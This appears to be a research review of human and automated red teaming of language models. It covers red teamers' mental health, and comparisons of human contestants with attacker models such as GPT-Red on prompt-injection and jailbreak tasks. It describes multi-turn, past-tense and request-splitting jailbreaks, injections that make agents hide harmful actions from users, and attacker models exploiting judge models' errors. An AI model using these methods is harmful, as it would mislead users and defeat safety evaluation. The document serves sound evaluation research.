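A better reply from supporters of automation is that independence needn't come from people. According to Ghanem, different models, conventional analysis programs and formal proofs can restore it for the kinds of flaw they cover. People also share blind spots. In a classic experiment that Ghanem cites, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem would still have people decide what a system ought to do, take responsibility for it and be able to shut it down, but none of those tasks requires them to write attacks.

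Bringing in other organisations deals with part of the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside assessors don't share OpenAI's incentives, but any AI models they use may have been trained on much of the same data as OpenAI's models.

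Panfilov and colleagues paired models from several families, and their data may already allow a better test. If attackers did worse against their own family than the capability gap predicts, that would support the argument.

### Judging an attacker without being one

A low attack success rate can mean that the target is robust or the attacker is poor, while a high one can mean that the target is weak or the judge model is too lenient. To tell which explanation is right, a supervisor needs to know what a good attack looks like and what a competent attacker would have tried. If people learn this mainly by attacking, a team that stops attacking by hand will eventually have nobody who can judge its attacker model.

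CSET's review of tools offers the closest support for keeping human red teamers. An organiser can judge people by their education, careers and reputations, but attacker models are harder to judge because a model that appears to know a subject often doesn't perform well in it. Over half of the testing tools used judge models. None explicitly supported human scoring, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the automated scores were. Full logs of a long run can overwhelm a reader, while a single success rate hides the differences between cases.

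GPT-Red's development shows why someone has to look at individual attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly exploited ambiguous rules, getting an automatic checker to record a successful attack when it was unclear that the target had done anything wrong. When they replayed the 2025 contest's attacks on GPT-5.6, the checker recorded one success, which a person inspected and found to be a grading error. These cases support keeping a person to read the attacks, but they don't show that this person has to be a practising red teamer.

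Supporters of automation could answer that measurement can replace much of this expertise. A developer can plant known flaws in a target and count how many the attacker finds, and reading that score takes no skill at attacking. But somebody has to choose the flaws, and an attacker could find every planted one and still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

An experiment could test whether people who supervise automated attacks need to practise attacking themselves. Researchers would give the same records of automated attacks to practising red teamers and to equally knowledgeable people who had only supervised. The records would contain deliberate faults, such as one trick repeated in different words or a harmless answer scored as a success. If both groups caught the faults equally often, supervisors would not need the practice, at least for faults of those kinds.

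## Harm to red teamers and how much of it automation removes

Red teaming can harm the people who do it by exposing them to harmful material, which they have to write, read and sometimes view. An attacker model takes over most of the writing, but it doesn't reliably reduce how much harmful material people read. Those who check its successful attacks may even read more.

Few researchers have studied the mental health of red teamers directly. Most of what is known comes from studies of content moderators, who review what users post online and remove what breaks a platform's rules.

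### Playing the malicious part

Unlike moderators, who judge material that others made, red teamers create the material they judge. According to Gillespie and colleagues, a red teamer may have to take on the persona of a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, invent a plan such a person might follow, and then judge how harmful the model's response is. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this interactional labour and argue that it carries risks that moderation doesn't.

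In a position paper with no participants, Pendse and colleagues reason from four other occupations: actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Their main worry is moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people do something that violates their own moral beliefs, or fail to prevent it. For example, American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had experienced.

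The comparison between red teamers and soldiers is a stretch, because red teamers hurt nobody and know that they are talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues respond to this objection by pointing to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew to be virtual. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text, as chatbots usually do. The experiment makes it plausible that simulated cruelty is unpleasant to carry out, but it doesn't show that stress during one session leads to lasting injury.

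In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (*AURA*, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or did red teaming, and interviewed 22. They later discussed the findings in workshops with 14. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming, and five of those nine also did other content work.

Some workers described moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a constant alertness to danger, which continued long after the exposure. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language, then brought the material back to the team. Zhang and colleagues also found that people could feel worse about themselves as they got better at making a model produce harmful output. Experience may therefore not protect red teamers as it does people in many other stressful jobs.

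On average, survey respondents reported milder effects than interviewees did. They rated their sleep between fair and good, and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. In the workshops, moral injury was among the three of eleven challenges that participants were least inclined to recognise, though only one of the 14 participants described their role as AI testing. The study shows that red teaming harms some people, but it can't show how many because Zhang and colleagues recruited through companies and personal referrals.

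*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a small South Korean experiment with measurements taken before and after red teaming. The 20 participants were students and graduates of regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the prestigious universities in Seoul. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

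Participants' distress, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose sharply. The mean change was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the changes. Negative mood rose almost as much. Participants also thought less of their group's standing afterward, although their individual self-esteem did not measurably change. Five had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One of the five reported a pounding heart and a tendency to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them.

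Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. Some found the work worthwhile, even though it could be upsetting, because it gave them a chance to protect people like themselves from a biased system.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group that only read the insults, so they can't separate the effect of provoking them from the effect of seeing them. They took the second measurement straight after the task, so they don't know how long the distress lasted. They had also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and an organiser who screens less carefully might see worse reactions. Still, the result complicates the case for recruiting people who know a harm first-hand, because the people best able to recognise an insult may also be the ones it hurts.

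### The workers who enjoyed it

By contrast, Ganguli and colleagues reported that the crowdworkers in their 2022 exercise enjoyed the task, felt motivated by the aim of making AI less harmful, and had no significant negative emotions.

The published ratings, however, come from people who reviewed finished conversations, not from people who made attacks. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 questionnaires, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "ashamed", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". One reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

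These ratings are therefore weak evidence about how playing a malicious part affects people, but useful evidence about the effects of reading what others have provoked, which Ganguli and colleagues considered potentially the riskier job. The reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, earned at least $20 an hour, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. Anyone who disliked the work could stop or ignore the questionnaire. The ratings suggest that reading harmful text needn't upset people who have this much control over it, but they are little guide to how it affects someone who has to do it all week to keep a job.

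### Distress among content moderators

The larger samples available are of content moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry. It found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4%, compared with 34.6% in an earlier anonymous survey. A third of the 160 had scores associated with clinical depression.

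The newer figure is more trustworthy because 80% of the workforce answered, whereas distressed moderators may have been especially likely to answer an open online survey. For comparison, 17.2% of students in a separate study scored in the same moderate-to-severe range, about seven percentage points below the moderators' rate. The moderators' average score was more than twice that of a general adult sample.

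Moderators who had daily exposure to content they found distressing scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those exposed weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly group scored about the same as people exposed less often still. Employers might therefore be able to prevent much of the harm by making exposure less than daily. But Spence and DeMarco surveyed people only once, and someone who is already distressed may find more of the material distressing.

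The 24.4% should not be applied directly to red teamers. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40. More than a third of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's sample had seen child sexual abuse material. Moderators often see recordings of real victims, while much of what red teamers see is model output. These differences suggest that red teamers would suffer less distress, but moral injury would increase it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

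Content moderation becomes a better guide to the harm red teamers face as their work is automated. Once an attacker model plays the malicious role, the person checking its successes reads one finished item after another and decides whether each breaks a rule, which is close to what a moderator does.

### What automation leaves for people to read

The most plausible benefit of automation is that people no longer have to think up the attacks. Some red teamers in the study by Zhang and colleagues already worked from prepared lists of prompts, and one found it reassuring that someone else had written them. An attacker model also spares people from writing attacks that respond to the target. If moral injury comes mainly from imagining and writing harmful things, automation could reduce it a lot, but nobody seems to have measured it in red teamers before and after their team adopted an attacker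 model.

People still write some examples for attacker models to imitate or vary, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-Red. They also label the data used to train judge models. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, had crowdworkers read pairs of responses and choose between them, then used the choices to train a model that scored harmfulness. Developers can reuse such labels for millions of attacks, but they need new labels for a new kind of harm.

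After a run, people audit a sample of the successful attacks, since judge models make mistakes. They also confirm the most severe findings before a developer acts on them. Confirming them requires little reading, but all of it is the worst material the attacker model obtained.

Automation can reduce how much red teamers read while increasing how much harmful material they see. Suppose a team working by hand reads 2,000 exchanges, of which 5%, or 100, are harmful. The team then switches to an attacker model that produces 100,000 exchanges with the same harmful share, so 5,000 are harmful. If the team audits 4% of the harmful exchanges and none of the others, it reads 200 exchanges, a tenth as many as before, but sees twice as many harmful ones.

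The number of harmful items that people read is

*N* × *h* × *a*,

where *N* is the number of exchanges, *h* is the share that are harmful and *a* is the share of harmful ones that people audit. In the example, the team would have to audit no more than 2% of the successes to avoid reading more harmful material than before.

The harmful material also becomes more concentrated. At one exchange a minute, the team working by hand would read for about 33 hours and see a harmful exchange every 20 minutes on average. The auditors would finish in under three and a half hours, but every exchange they read would be harmful. If ten people had shared the original work and two did the auditing, the load per person would rise from 10 harmful exchanges to 100. A manager who measured only hours would miss this increase.

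Exposure doesn't have to rise with the number of attacks, because a team can audit a fixed number of successes instead of a fixed share. Checking 100 chosen at random lets the team estimate the judge model's error rate among all the successes to within about ten percentage points, whether there are 5,000 or 500,000. But a sample of that size will usually miss a failure that appears only a few times in the whole run, so a team that wants to find rare failures has to read more.

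Assuming the same harmful share before and after automation is also a simplification, because training an attacker model to succeed raises the share and training the target model to resist lowers it. Since GPT-Red learned to draw out the most harmful responses, its jailbreaks may be worse to read than an ordinary red teamer's. Pendse and colleagues predict, without offering measurements, that if attacker models handle the familiar harms, people may be left with fringe material that is rare in the models' training data and more disturbing than what red teamers see now.

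Many prompt injections don't expose red teamers to upsetting material. The attack may make an agent send a secret key to the wrong address or cut the price of an item in a vending machine. Automating such attacks saves a great deal of labour but spares red teamers little distress. The psychological benefit of automation depends on how much of the automated work concerns abuse, violence, hatred and similar subjects.

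### Other ways to protect people

Employers can protect red teamers without using an attacker model. At least some evidence supports most of the alternatives, though nearly all of it comes from content moderation.

Limits on exposure time have the best support. Besides the link between daily exposure and distress, Zhang and colleagues found that sleep was worse among people with more hours of exposure a week (a correlation of 0.36) and more unbroken hours a day (0.43). Neither result proves that shorter shifts would help, but both suggest it, and a limit is easy to try.

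Rotation moves workers between kinds of content to give them a break from the worst material, and it might also help them keep their skill at attacking. Spence and DeMarco recommend it together with compulsory breaks, citing earlier research in jobs with high exposure. Pendse and colleagues recommend varied projects, based on advice for social workers. Rotation spreads the harmful material among more people without reducing the total amount, which helps if harm comes mainly from daily exposure but helps less if even occasional exposure is harmful.

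Blurring has been tested more directly. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced negative feelings while the work remained efficient. This could help red teamers who test image generators, but it's less useful for text because someone has to read a response to judge it. Measures meant to help can also backfire. In another study the paper cites, experienced moderators reported more stress after researchers showed them cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks.

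Opt-outs and warnings are easy to provide, and Ganguli and colleagues used both, but people don't always stop when they might need to. Kim and colleagues told participants that they could leave at any time with full pay. Only one ended the task early, so at least four of the five who had worrying reactions continued to the end. Stopping may be even harder for employees, because refusing a task can count against them.

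Professionals in the field warned Ganguli and colleagues that quotas add to the stress of harmful content. The team therefore chose to pay people for their time, but managed to do so only for the reviewers. Most of the attackers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they still had a reason to hurry. The advice against quotas rests on professional experience, since nobody compared the two ways of paying.

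The evidence on counselling is mixed. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their employer's well-being services were no less distressed overall than those who didn't, but had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. An earlier survey had found no such link. People in distress are more likely to seek help, so a simple comparison could hide a real benefit. About 31% of the moderators had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were more distressed. Low use doesn't show that a service is unnecessary. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who conclude that an event was safe because nobody visited the therapists on call.

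Preventive training might work better than waiting for people to ask for help. Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who attended resilience sessions during paid working time. Secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50 for more than a year, and burnout rose by about one point. The stable scores are encouraging, but the training may not be the reason for them. The company had screened these workers for resilience before hiring them, only 131 answered the third survey, and there was no control group. The researchers also work for TaskUs.

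Unlike these measures, automation can remove most of the writing, but it can also multiply the harmful material awaiting review. It works best with a cap on how much each auditor reads, because without one the savings can go entirely into running more attacks.

### Who does the remaining work

The people who benefit from automation may not be the ones who do the remaining work. For example, an in-house red teamer may stop writing attacks while a contractor elsewhere labels the examples that train the judge model. Gillespie and colleagues report growing efforts to move red teaming from employees to outside vendors, often overseas, where workers tend to have less job security and fewer protections. They also worry that automation will make the remaining workers less visible and divert money from their care.

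Access to support already differs by contract. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that well-being sessions "are not for vendors". Confidentiality agreements can make such gaps harder to discover by stopping contractors from describing their working conditions.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including staff of outsourcing firms. They found that work with harmful content fell disproportionately on marginalised people. Eleven of the 15 participants in the main round of interviews had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they considered poorly suited to their needs. Automation had therefore brought most of these workers no relief.

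Data labelling shows how the remaining work could change. *Locating Risk* (2025) says that as routine labelling is automated, people increasingly receive complex and sensitive tasks, such as marking hate speech or simulating harmful behaviour for tests. It bases this on earlier studies and gives no figure, but the claim is consistent with auditing, where machines handle the harmless majority of cases and people see the rest.

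Outsourced workers can be well supported. Nearly all the moderators in the TaskUs study worked in Southeast Asia or India, and they had paid time for their training sessions. At the company Spence and DeMarco surveyed, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their well-being had improved, perhaps because the company had designed a support service specifically for moderators. Working conditions can evidently matter as much as the material. To know whether an attacker model has made the work safer, a developer would have to count the harmful items each person reads in a week, including the labellers and auditors its vendors employ.

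## Head-to-head tests of people and automated attackers

Three published tests compare people with automated attackers, and their results seem to contradict one another. On a hacking platform called Crucible, users who automated their attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users working by hand. In a contest described in October 2025, people succeeded in all 29 scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted successes, especially whether they measured people individually or as a group.

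### People who chose to automate

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free platform for practising attacks on AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user has to extract a secret from a language model. Users can type their attempts into a chat window or send them from a program, for which Crucible provides sample code. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days.

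The study mainly measured the share of cases that ended in a solution, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case, rather than the usual success rate per attempt or per scenario. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but 48.8% of cases did, because people kept trying. Automation was used in 347 cases, about one in 20. The 160 purely automated cases had a success rate of 76.9%, and the 187 that mixed automation with manual work had a success rate of 63.1%.

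"Automated" here mostly means that a person wrote a script. The person still decided what to try, and the script sent variations faster than anyone could type. Crucible therefore compares people who used tools with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about an attacker model working alone. The mixed group includes people who failed by hand and then turned to a script, so it probably contains more of the cases that had already gone badly, and its lower success rate doesn't show that human involvement makes attacks less successful.

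Users also chose their own method. Someone willing to write a program for a puzzle is likely to be more skilled or more determined than the average visitor, and might have done better by hand too. The way sessions were sorted adds to the problem. Mulla and colleagues first labelled any session of ten or fewer attempts as manual, so a visitor who tried three prompts and left was counted as a manual failure. The median user made only 18 attempts across all challenges. Two language models then classified the less obvious sessions, and their results differed considerably. Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions as automated, while GPT-4o labelled 881.

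The published rates for each challenge suggest that automation's higher success rate doesn't come from people using it on easier challenges. If the automated cases had succeeded at the manual rate for the same challenges, about 48% would have ended in a solution, almost exactly the overall manual rate. The gap must come from the people, their persistence or the automation itself, and the data can't separate these. Persistence could explain much of the gap, because automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and one of 472 almost always.

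Manual attacks had a higher success rate than automated ones in five of the 30 challenges. In one of these the margin was one percentage point (51% to 50%), and in another only two users tried automation, and both failed. Too few users tried automation in any of the five to show what people do better than automated attackers.

The paper's claim about speed is weaker still. Its abstract says that successful manual attacks were often 5.2 times as fast as automated ones, but it gives median times of 1.5 minutes for manual attacks and 11.6 for automated ones, a ratio of 7.7. Neither ratio is a good measure of the methods' relative speed, because a person who solves a challenge in 90 seconds has no reason to write a script, so automation is left with the slower challenges. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also suggest that automation suits systematic searching and people suit creative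 reasoning, yet on one challenge that they class as systematic, the typical solver took 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 with automation.

Most of the challenges used models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, which were already old when the study ended. Dreadnode also appears to have a commercial interest in the answer, because *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, lists it among the providers of automated red teaming. The Crucible results are decent evidence that persistent attackers with scripts outperform casual ones without them, but they only weakly support replacing a skilled red teamer with an attacker model.

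### A crowd against one automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested human and automated attackers on the same scenarios. Its main purpose was to test 12 published defences against attackers that adapt to them. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. An appendix compares the human and automated attackers on 29 scenarios, all indirect prompt injections against agents that handle messages, calendars or travel. The scenarios paired various defences with various target models, including versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.

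The human attackers were contestants in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They typed attacks into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, and immediately learned whether each attack had worked. The automated attacker used evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated new attacks based on a selection of earlier ones, and a second model scored each result from 1 to 10 to guide the next round. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

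In each of the 29 scenarios, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 (69%). Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in about 22 (75%), and the other two did worse than the search.

In the same experiment, then, people win easily, win narrowly or lose, depending on which people are counted. The narrow win is too small to mean much, because with 29 scenarios the standard error of a 69% success rate is about nine percentage points. Picking the best of three people after seeing their scores also favours the human side. A single run of the search was roughly as good as a strong, persistent contestant and clearly worse than the crowd.

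The crowd had far more attempts, though. Nasr and colleagues report that people collectively needed fewer queries than the search, but they appear to count each participant's queries separately. If 100 people make 50 attempts each, the target receives 5,000 attempts, over six times the search's limit. The search also had only one run at each scenario, although its results varied a lot between runs. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several short runs might have done better than one long one.

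Other features of the contest may have held individuals back. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read). The shortest one in each challenge won $200, so contestants had a reason to keep trimming attacks that already worked instead of moving on to unsolved scenarios. They also spread their effort unevenly, while the search treated every scenario alike. Nasr and colleagues say that equal numbers of attempts would have made the comparison with individuals more reliable.

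### What pooling does to a success rate

The formula for repeated attempts by one attacker also applies to a crowd. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding in a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 100, that is 99.4%. Even with *p* at 1%, 300 people would have a 95% chance. A crowd can therefore succeed in nearly every scenario even when its typical member rarely succeeds. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the success rate per attempt on some challenges rounded to 0.0%, yet someone succeeded on every challenge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that drew 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. About 3% of the attacks succeeded, or over 60,000.

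The pooled rate suits a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, because many people can attack a public model. But a developer deciding whether to hire another red teamer or pay for another run of an attacker model needs to know how much that person or run would add, which the pooled rate doesn't measure.

Attacker models can also be pooled, but the gain depends on how much the search's chance of success varies between scenarios. The 69% is an average, and some scenarios are probably much harder for the search than others. If each run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios (1 − 0.31³), nearly matching the crowd. If the search always succeeded in the same 20 scenarios and never in the other nine, more runs would not raise the 69%.

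The general formula for *n* runs is

expected share of scenarios broken = 1 − average over scenarios of (1 − *p*ₛ)^*n*,

where *p*ₛ is the chance of success in scenario *s* on one run. For more than one run, this is always lower than the simple formula gives for the average chance, unless every scenario is equally hard. Imagine that the search has a 95% chance in half the scenarios and a 43% chance in the rest. The average is still 69%, but three runs would break 91% of scenarios, not 97%.

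Real failures are correlated because the runs use the same model and instructions to write attacks, and the same critic to decide which ones to develop. If a scenario needs an idea that the model rarely proposes, or that the critic marks down, most runs will fail on it. Varying the models, instructions and critics across runs should help more than repeating the same setup, though Nasr and colleagues didn't test this.

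People's failures are correlated too, because contestants read the same advice and copy tricks that work. Participation is also uneven. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later contest, the 50 most active of 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Treating such a contest as 464 equal attackers would greatly exaggerate the benefit of adding people.

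### Where GPT-Red's opponents came from

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from this later contest, which Gray Swan ran for three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. The contest had 13 target models and 41 scenarios, all indirect prompt injections. Most scenarios had two tests of whether an attack succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken a particular harmful action, and a judge model checked whether the agent's reply hid this from the user.

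Wallace and colleagues built an internal copy of the contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by models. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the results that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

The 13% is hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the figure and there is no obvious way to derive it from the contest's published data. It can't be the contest's success rate per attempt, because Dziemian and colleagues found that this rate (successful attacks divided by all attempts) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable of the 13 models.

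It also cannot be the share of scenarios that people collectively broke. Dziemian and colleagues also assembled a collection of successful attacks, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario. The collection includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, so these came from at least 13 scenarios. GPT-5.1 faced at most 37, so the contestants collectively broke at least 35% of its scenarios. The true share could be much higher, because 13 scenarios would account for all 109 attacks only if they averaged more than eight each.

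One success rate from the contest does come close to the result of OpenAI's test. Contestants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging, and 8,648 of 67,634 submissions succeeded across all 13 target models, or 12.8%. The match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI's test had only one target.

OpenAI may instead have replayed the contestants' attacks against GPT-5.1. This would fit its description of replacing the human attacks with new ones, but it would put people at a disadvantage, because all but those 109 of the 2,679 attacks in the collection came from successes against other models. Even attacks that had worked on a model often failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. However, OpenAI's announcement says that the human red teamers proposed their attacks against GPT-5.1, which doesn't sound like a replay.

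The 13% for people probably describes a typical attack by one person. When Wallace and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, for a single attack that it couldn't test first, it did about as well as the people. One untested attack is very unlikely to match the combined results of hundreds of contestants over three weeks. If that is right, OpenAI compared an attacker that could test its attacks first with the average attack from a crowd, and left out the crowd's main advantage, which is that only one member has to succeed.

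### Unequal access and effort

GPT-Red could test its attacks in ways the contestants could not. It could write programs to generate and compare variations. Its testing tool could return feedback from judge models and the probability the target had assigned to each token. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack came close to working, even though the reply alone may not.

The contestants, however, saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could watch the agent respond. In some respects they may have had more information than GPT-Red, which in training typically received only the user's latest message and the original material it was to alter.

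Effort was also unequal. GPT-Red had trained at length by attacking other GPT models, and then attacked only GPT-5.1. The contestants could choose among 13 targets with disguised names, so they couldn't look up a model's known weaknesses. GPT-5.1 became a target only in the last wave and received fewer attempts than the other models.

The requirement to hide the attack could matter as much as any of this. Against robust models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% to 46% of attacks that caused the harmful action also passed the judge model's test of whether the reply hid the attack. OpenAI's description of its internal copy doesn't mention this test. If the copy counted only the harmful action, GPT-Red had an easier task than the contestants, and the difference could be more than twofold.

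The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is much better controlled. GPT-5.5 improved greatly when it could test its attacks, and Wallace and colleagues plotted success against the number of tests for both models. GPT-Red succeeded more often at the same number of tests, and it also tended to run more of them. This is good evidence that its training made it a better attacker. No similar curve exists for people attacking the same target.

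### Counting the same way

| Test | Human side | Automated side | Unit of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Users who worked by hand | Users who ran scripts, some of whom also worked by hand | One user solving one challenge | Automation 69.5%, manual 47.6% |
| Nasr and colleagues, crowd | All contestants together | One run of a search | One scenario | People 100%, search 69% |
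| Nasr and colleagues, individuals | Three people who tried every scenario | One run of a search | One scenario | Best person 75%, search 69%, other two lower |
| OpenAI | Contestants, counted in an unexplained way | GPT-Red, able to test its attacks | One scenario for GPT-Red, unclear for people | GPT-Red 84%, people 13% |

The results of the three tests differ much less when automated attackers are compared with individuals and crowds separately. Automation did better than the typical individual on Crucible and probably in OpenAI's test, and it beat two of the three individuals who completed all 29 scenarios. Only a crowd clearly beat an automated attacker, and that attacker was a single run of a search using a 2025 model that had not been specially trained to attack.

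GPT-Red is very likely better than the average contestant at attacks of this kind. Even if the true figure for people is several times OpenAI's 13%, it would still be well below GPT-Red's 84%. It is unknown whether GPT-Red would beat the contest's best people, given the same access, or all the contestants combined. The 35% that can be calculated for the whole crowd is only a minimum. No later test seems to settle either question.

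### A fair trial

Chouldechova and colleagues compare claims about attack success rates to claims about medical treatments. A higher two-year survival rate on a new drug doesn't show that it is better than an old drug whose survival rate was measured at three years. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, the two rates must describe comparable quantities, and each must validly measure what it is meant to measure. All three tests fall short of the first condition when used to decide whether a model can replace a person.

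An open contest mixes experts with people who quit after a few prompts. A trial should recruit experienced red teamers through a qualifying test and assign them scenarios at random, so that nobody can avoid the hard ones. It should have three groups: people working without an attacker model, the attacker model working alone, and people directing the attacker model. The third group is needed because most developers plan to combine people and models, and none of the three existing tests measured that combination properly. The mixed cases on Crucible come closest, but those users chose their own methods.

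People and attacker models should be given the same goal, the same view of the conversation and the same feedback after each attempt. If the attacker model receives token probabilities, people should have them too, with software that makes them readable. The target should be new to both. If an attacker model has already trained against the target or closely related models, that practice should be counted among the resources it used.

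**Time and cost.** No single budget is fair to both sides, because attacker models work so much faster than people. The trial should therefore report one comparison with equal numbers of attempts, to measure how good each attack is, and another with equal spending, to measure what a developer gets for its money. A model that loses the first comparison could easily win the second. The spending should include recruiting people, checking results, and a share of the attacker model's training, which was very expensive for GPT-Red.

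**Incentives.** Red teamers should receive an hourly wage plus a bonus for each scenario they break, with no reward for short attacks or for polishing ones that already work. The attacker model should have the same goal. Both sides should have to hide their attacks if and only if a realistic attacker would need to.

**What counts as success.** *GreyZone* points out that an agent's reply can suggest it obeyed an attack when it took no harmful action, and that an agent can cause harm without its reply showing it. The judge should therefore check what the agent did, such as whether it sent an email. People who don't know which side wrote each attack should review a random sample of the verdicts, including attacks judged to have failed, and the organisers should publish the judge's error rate for each side. An attacker model trained against a judge model may have learned to exploit the judge's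 mistakes, which would inflate the automated score.

Each scenario should go to five red teamers and to five separate runs of the attacker model. The organisers could then compare an average person with an average run, and five people with five runs, without comparing a group with a single attacker. To compare the best person with the best run, they should choose each using half of that attacker's scenarios and score only the other half, because luck inflates the scores used to choose a winner.

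A trial like this would be affordable for a large developer. If each of 200 scenarios were given to five people for an hour each, the trial would take 1,000 hours of red teaming, or ten hours from each of 100 people. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed for human researchers, their time would cost $150,000. The margin of error on the difference between the two sides would be roughly ten percentage points, so the trial could confirm or refute a gap as large as the one OpenAI reported, but not one as small as the gap between the best contestant and the search.

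The organisers should also publish which scenarios each side broke, not only how many. Suppose the human red teamers and the automated attacker each break 70% of scenarios. If they break the same 70%, dropping the human red teamers would miss none of the failures found, but if the two sides break every scenario between them, it would miss 30%.

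## Attacks that only people, or only machines, have found

Two attackers can break the same scenario by different methods, and a developer who blocks one method may leave the other open. Neither success rates nor a list of the scenarios each attacker broke will show which methods were used. Dropping human red teamers is therefore risky if they find methods that attacker models don't, even when the goal is fixed in advance.

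### Multi-turn attacks

Panfilov and colleagues name three kinds of attack that people discovered and automated attackers had not produced on their own: multi-turn attacks, putting a request in the past tense, and splitting a request into parts. Once discovered, these methods worked on many different models.

The clearest evidence on multi-turn attacks comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which sells red teaming. They tried 240 harmful requests against four defences, all built on the same small Llama model. Up to three experienced red teamers attempted each request, each with 30 minutes and no knowledge of what the others had tried. A human reviewer and a judge model checked the successes. Six automated attack programs tried the same requests on three of the defences, and a request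 counted as a success if any of the six succeeded.

People succeeded on more requests than the six programs combined against each of the three defences, by between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points. Even if people also succeeded on every request that the programs did, at least 47 of the 240 requests succeeded only for people against the defence with the smallest gap, and at least 157 against the one with the largest.

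The fourth defence was closed, so Li and colleagues used its developers' published results, in which every automated attack had a 0% success rate. Human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. They also succeeded more often against this defence than against one of the open ones that had done worse in automated tests, so choosing between the two by automated scores would have meant picking the one that people found easier to break.

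But the programs could send only one message, while about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one. The experiment therefore shows that long conversations expose weaknesses that single messages miss, but not that people are better at long conversations, because it tested no program that could hold one. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an existing program for multi-turn attacks, because its code was not yet public.

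Automated attackers now use the basic method too. Panfilov and colleagues used Crescendo in their 2025 experiments. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares 37 automated methods on 20 models, found that the strongest attacks now adapt to the target, run over several messages or use several models together. Fixed templates often succeeded less than 20% of the time against the best-defended models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

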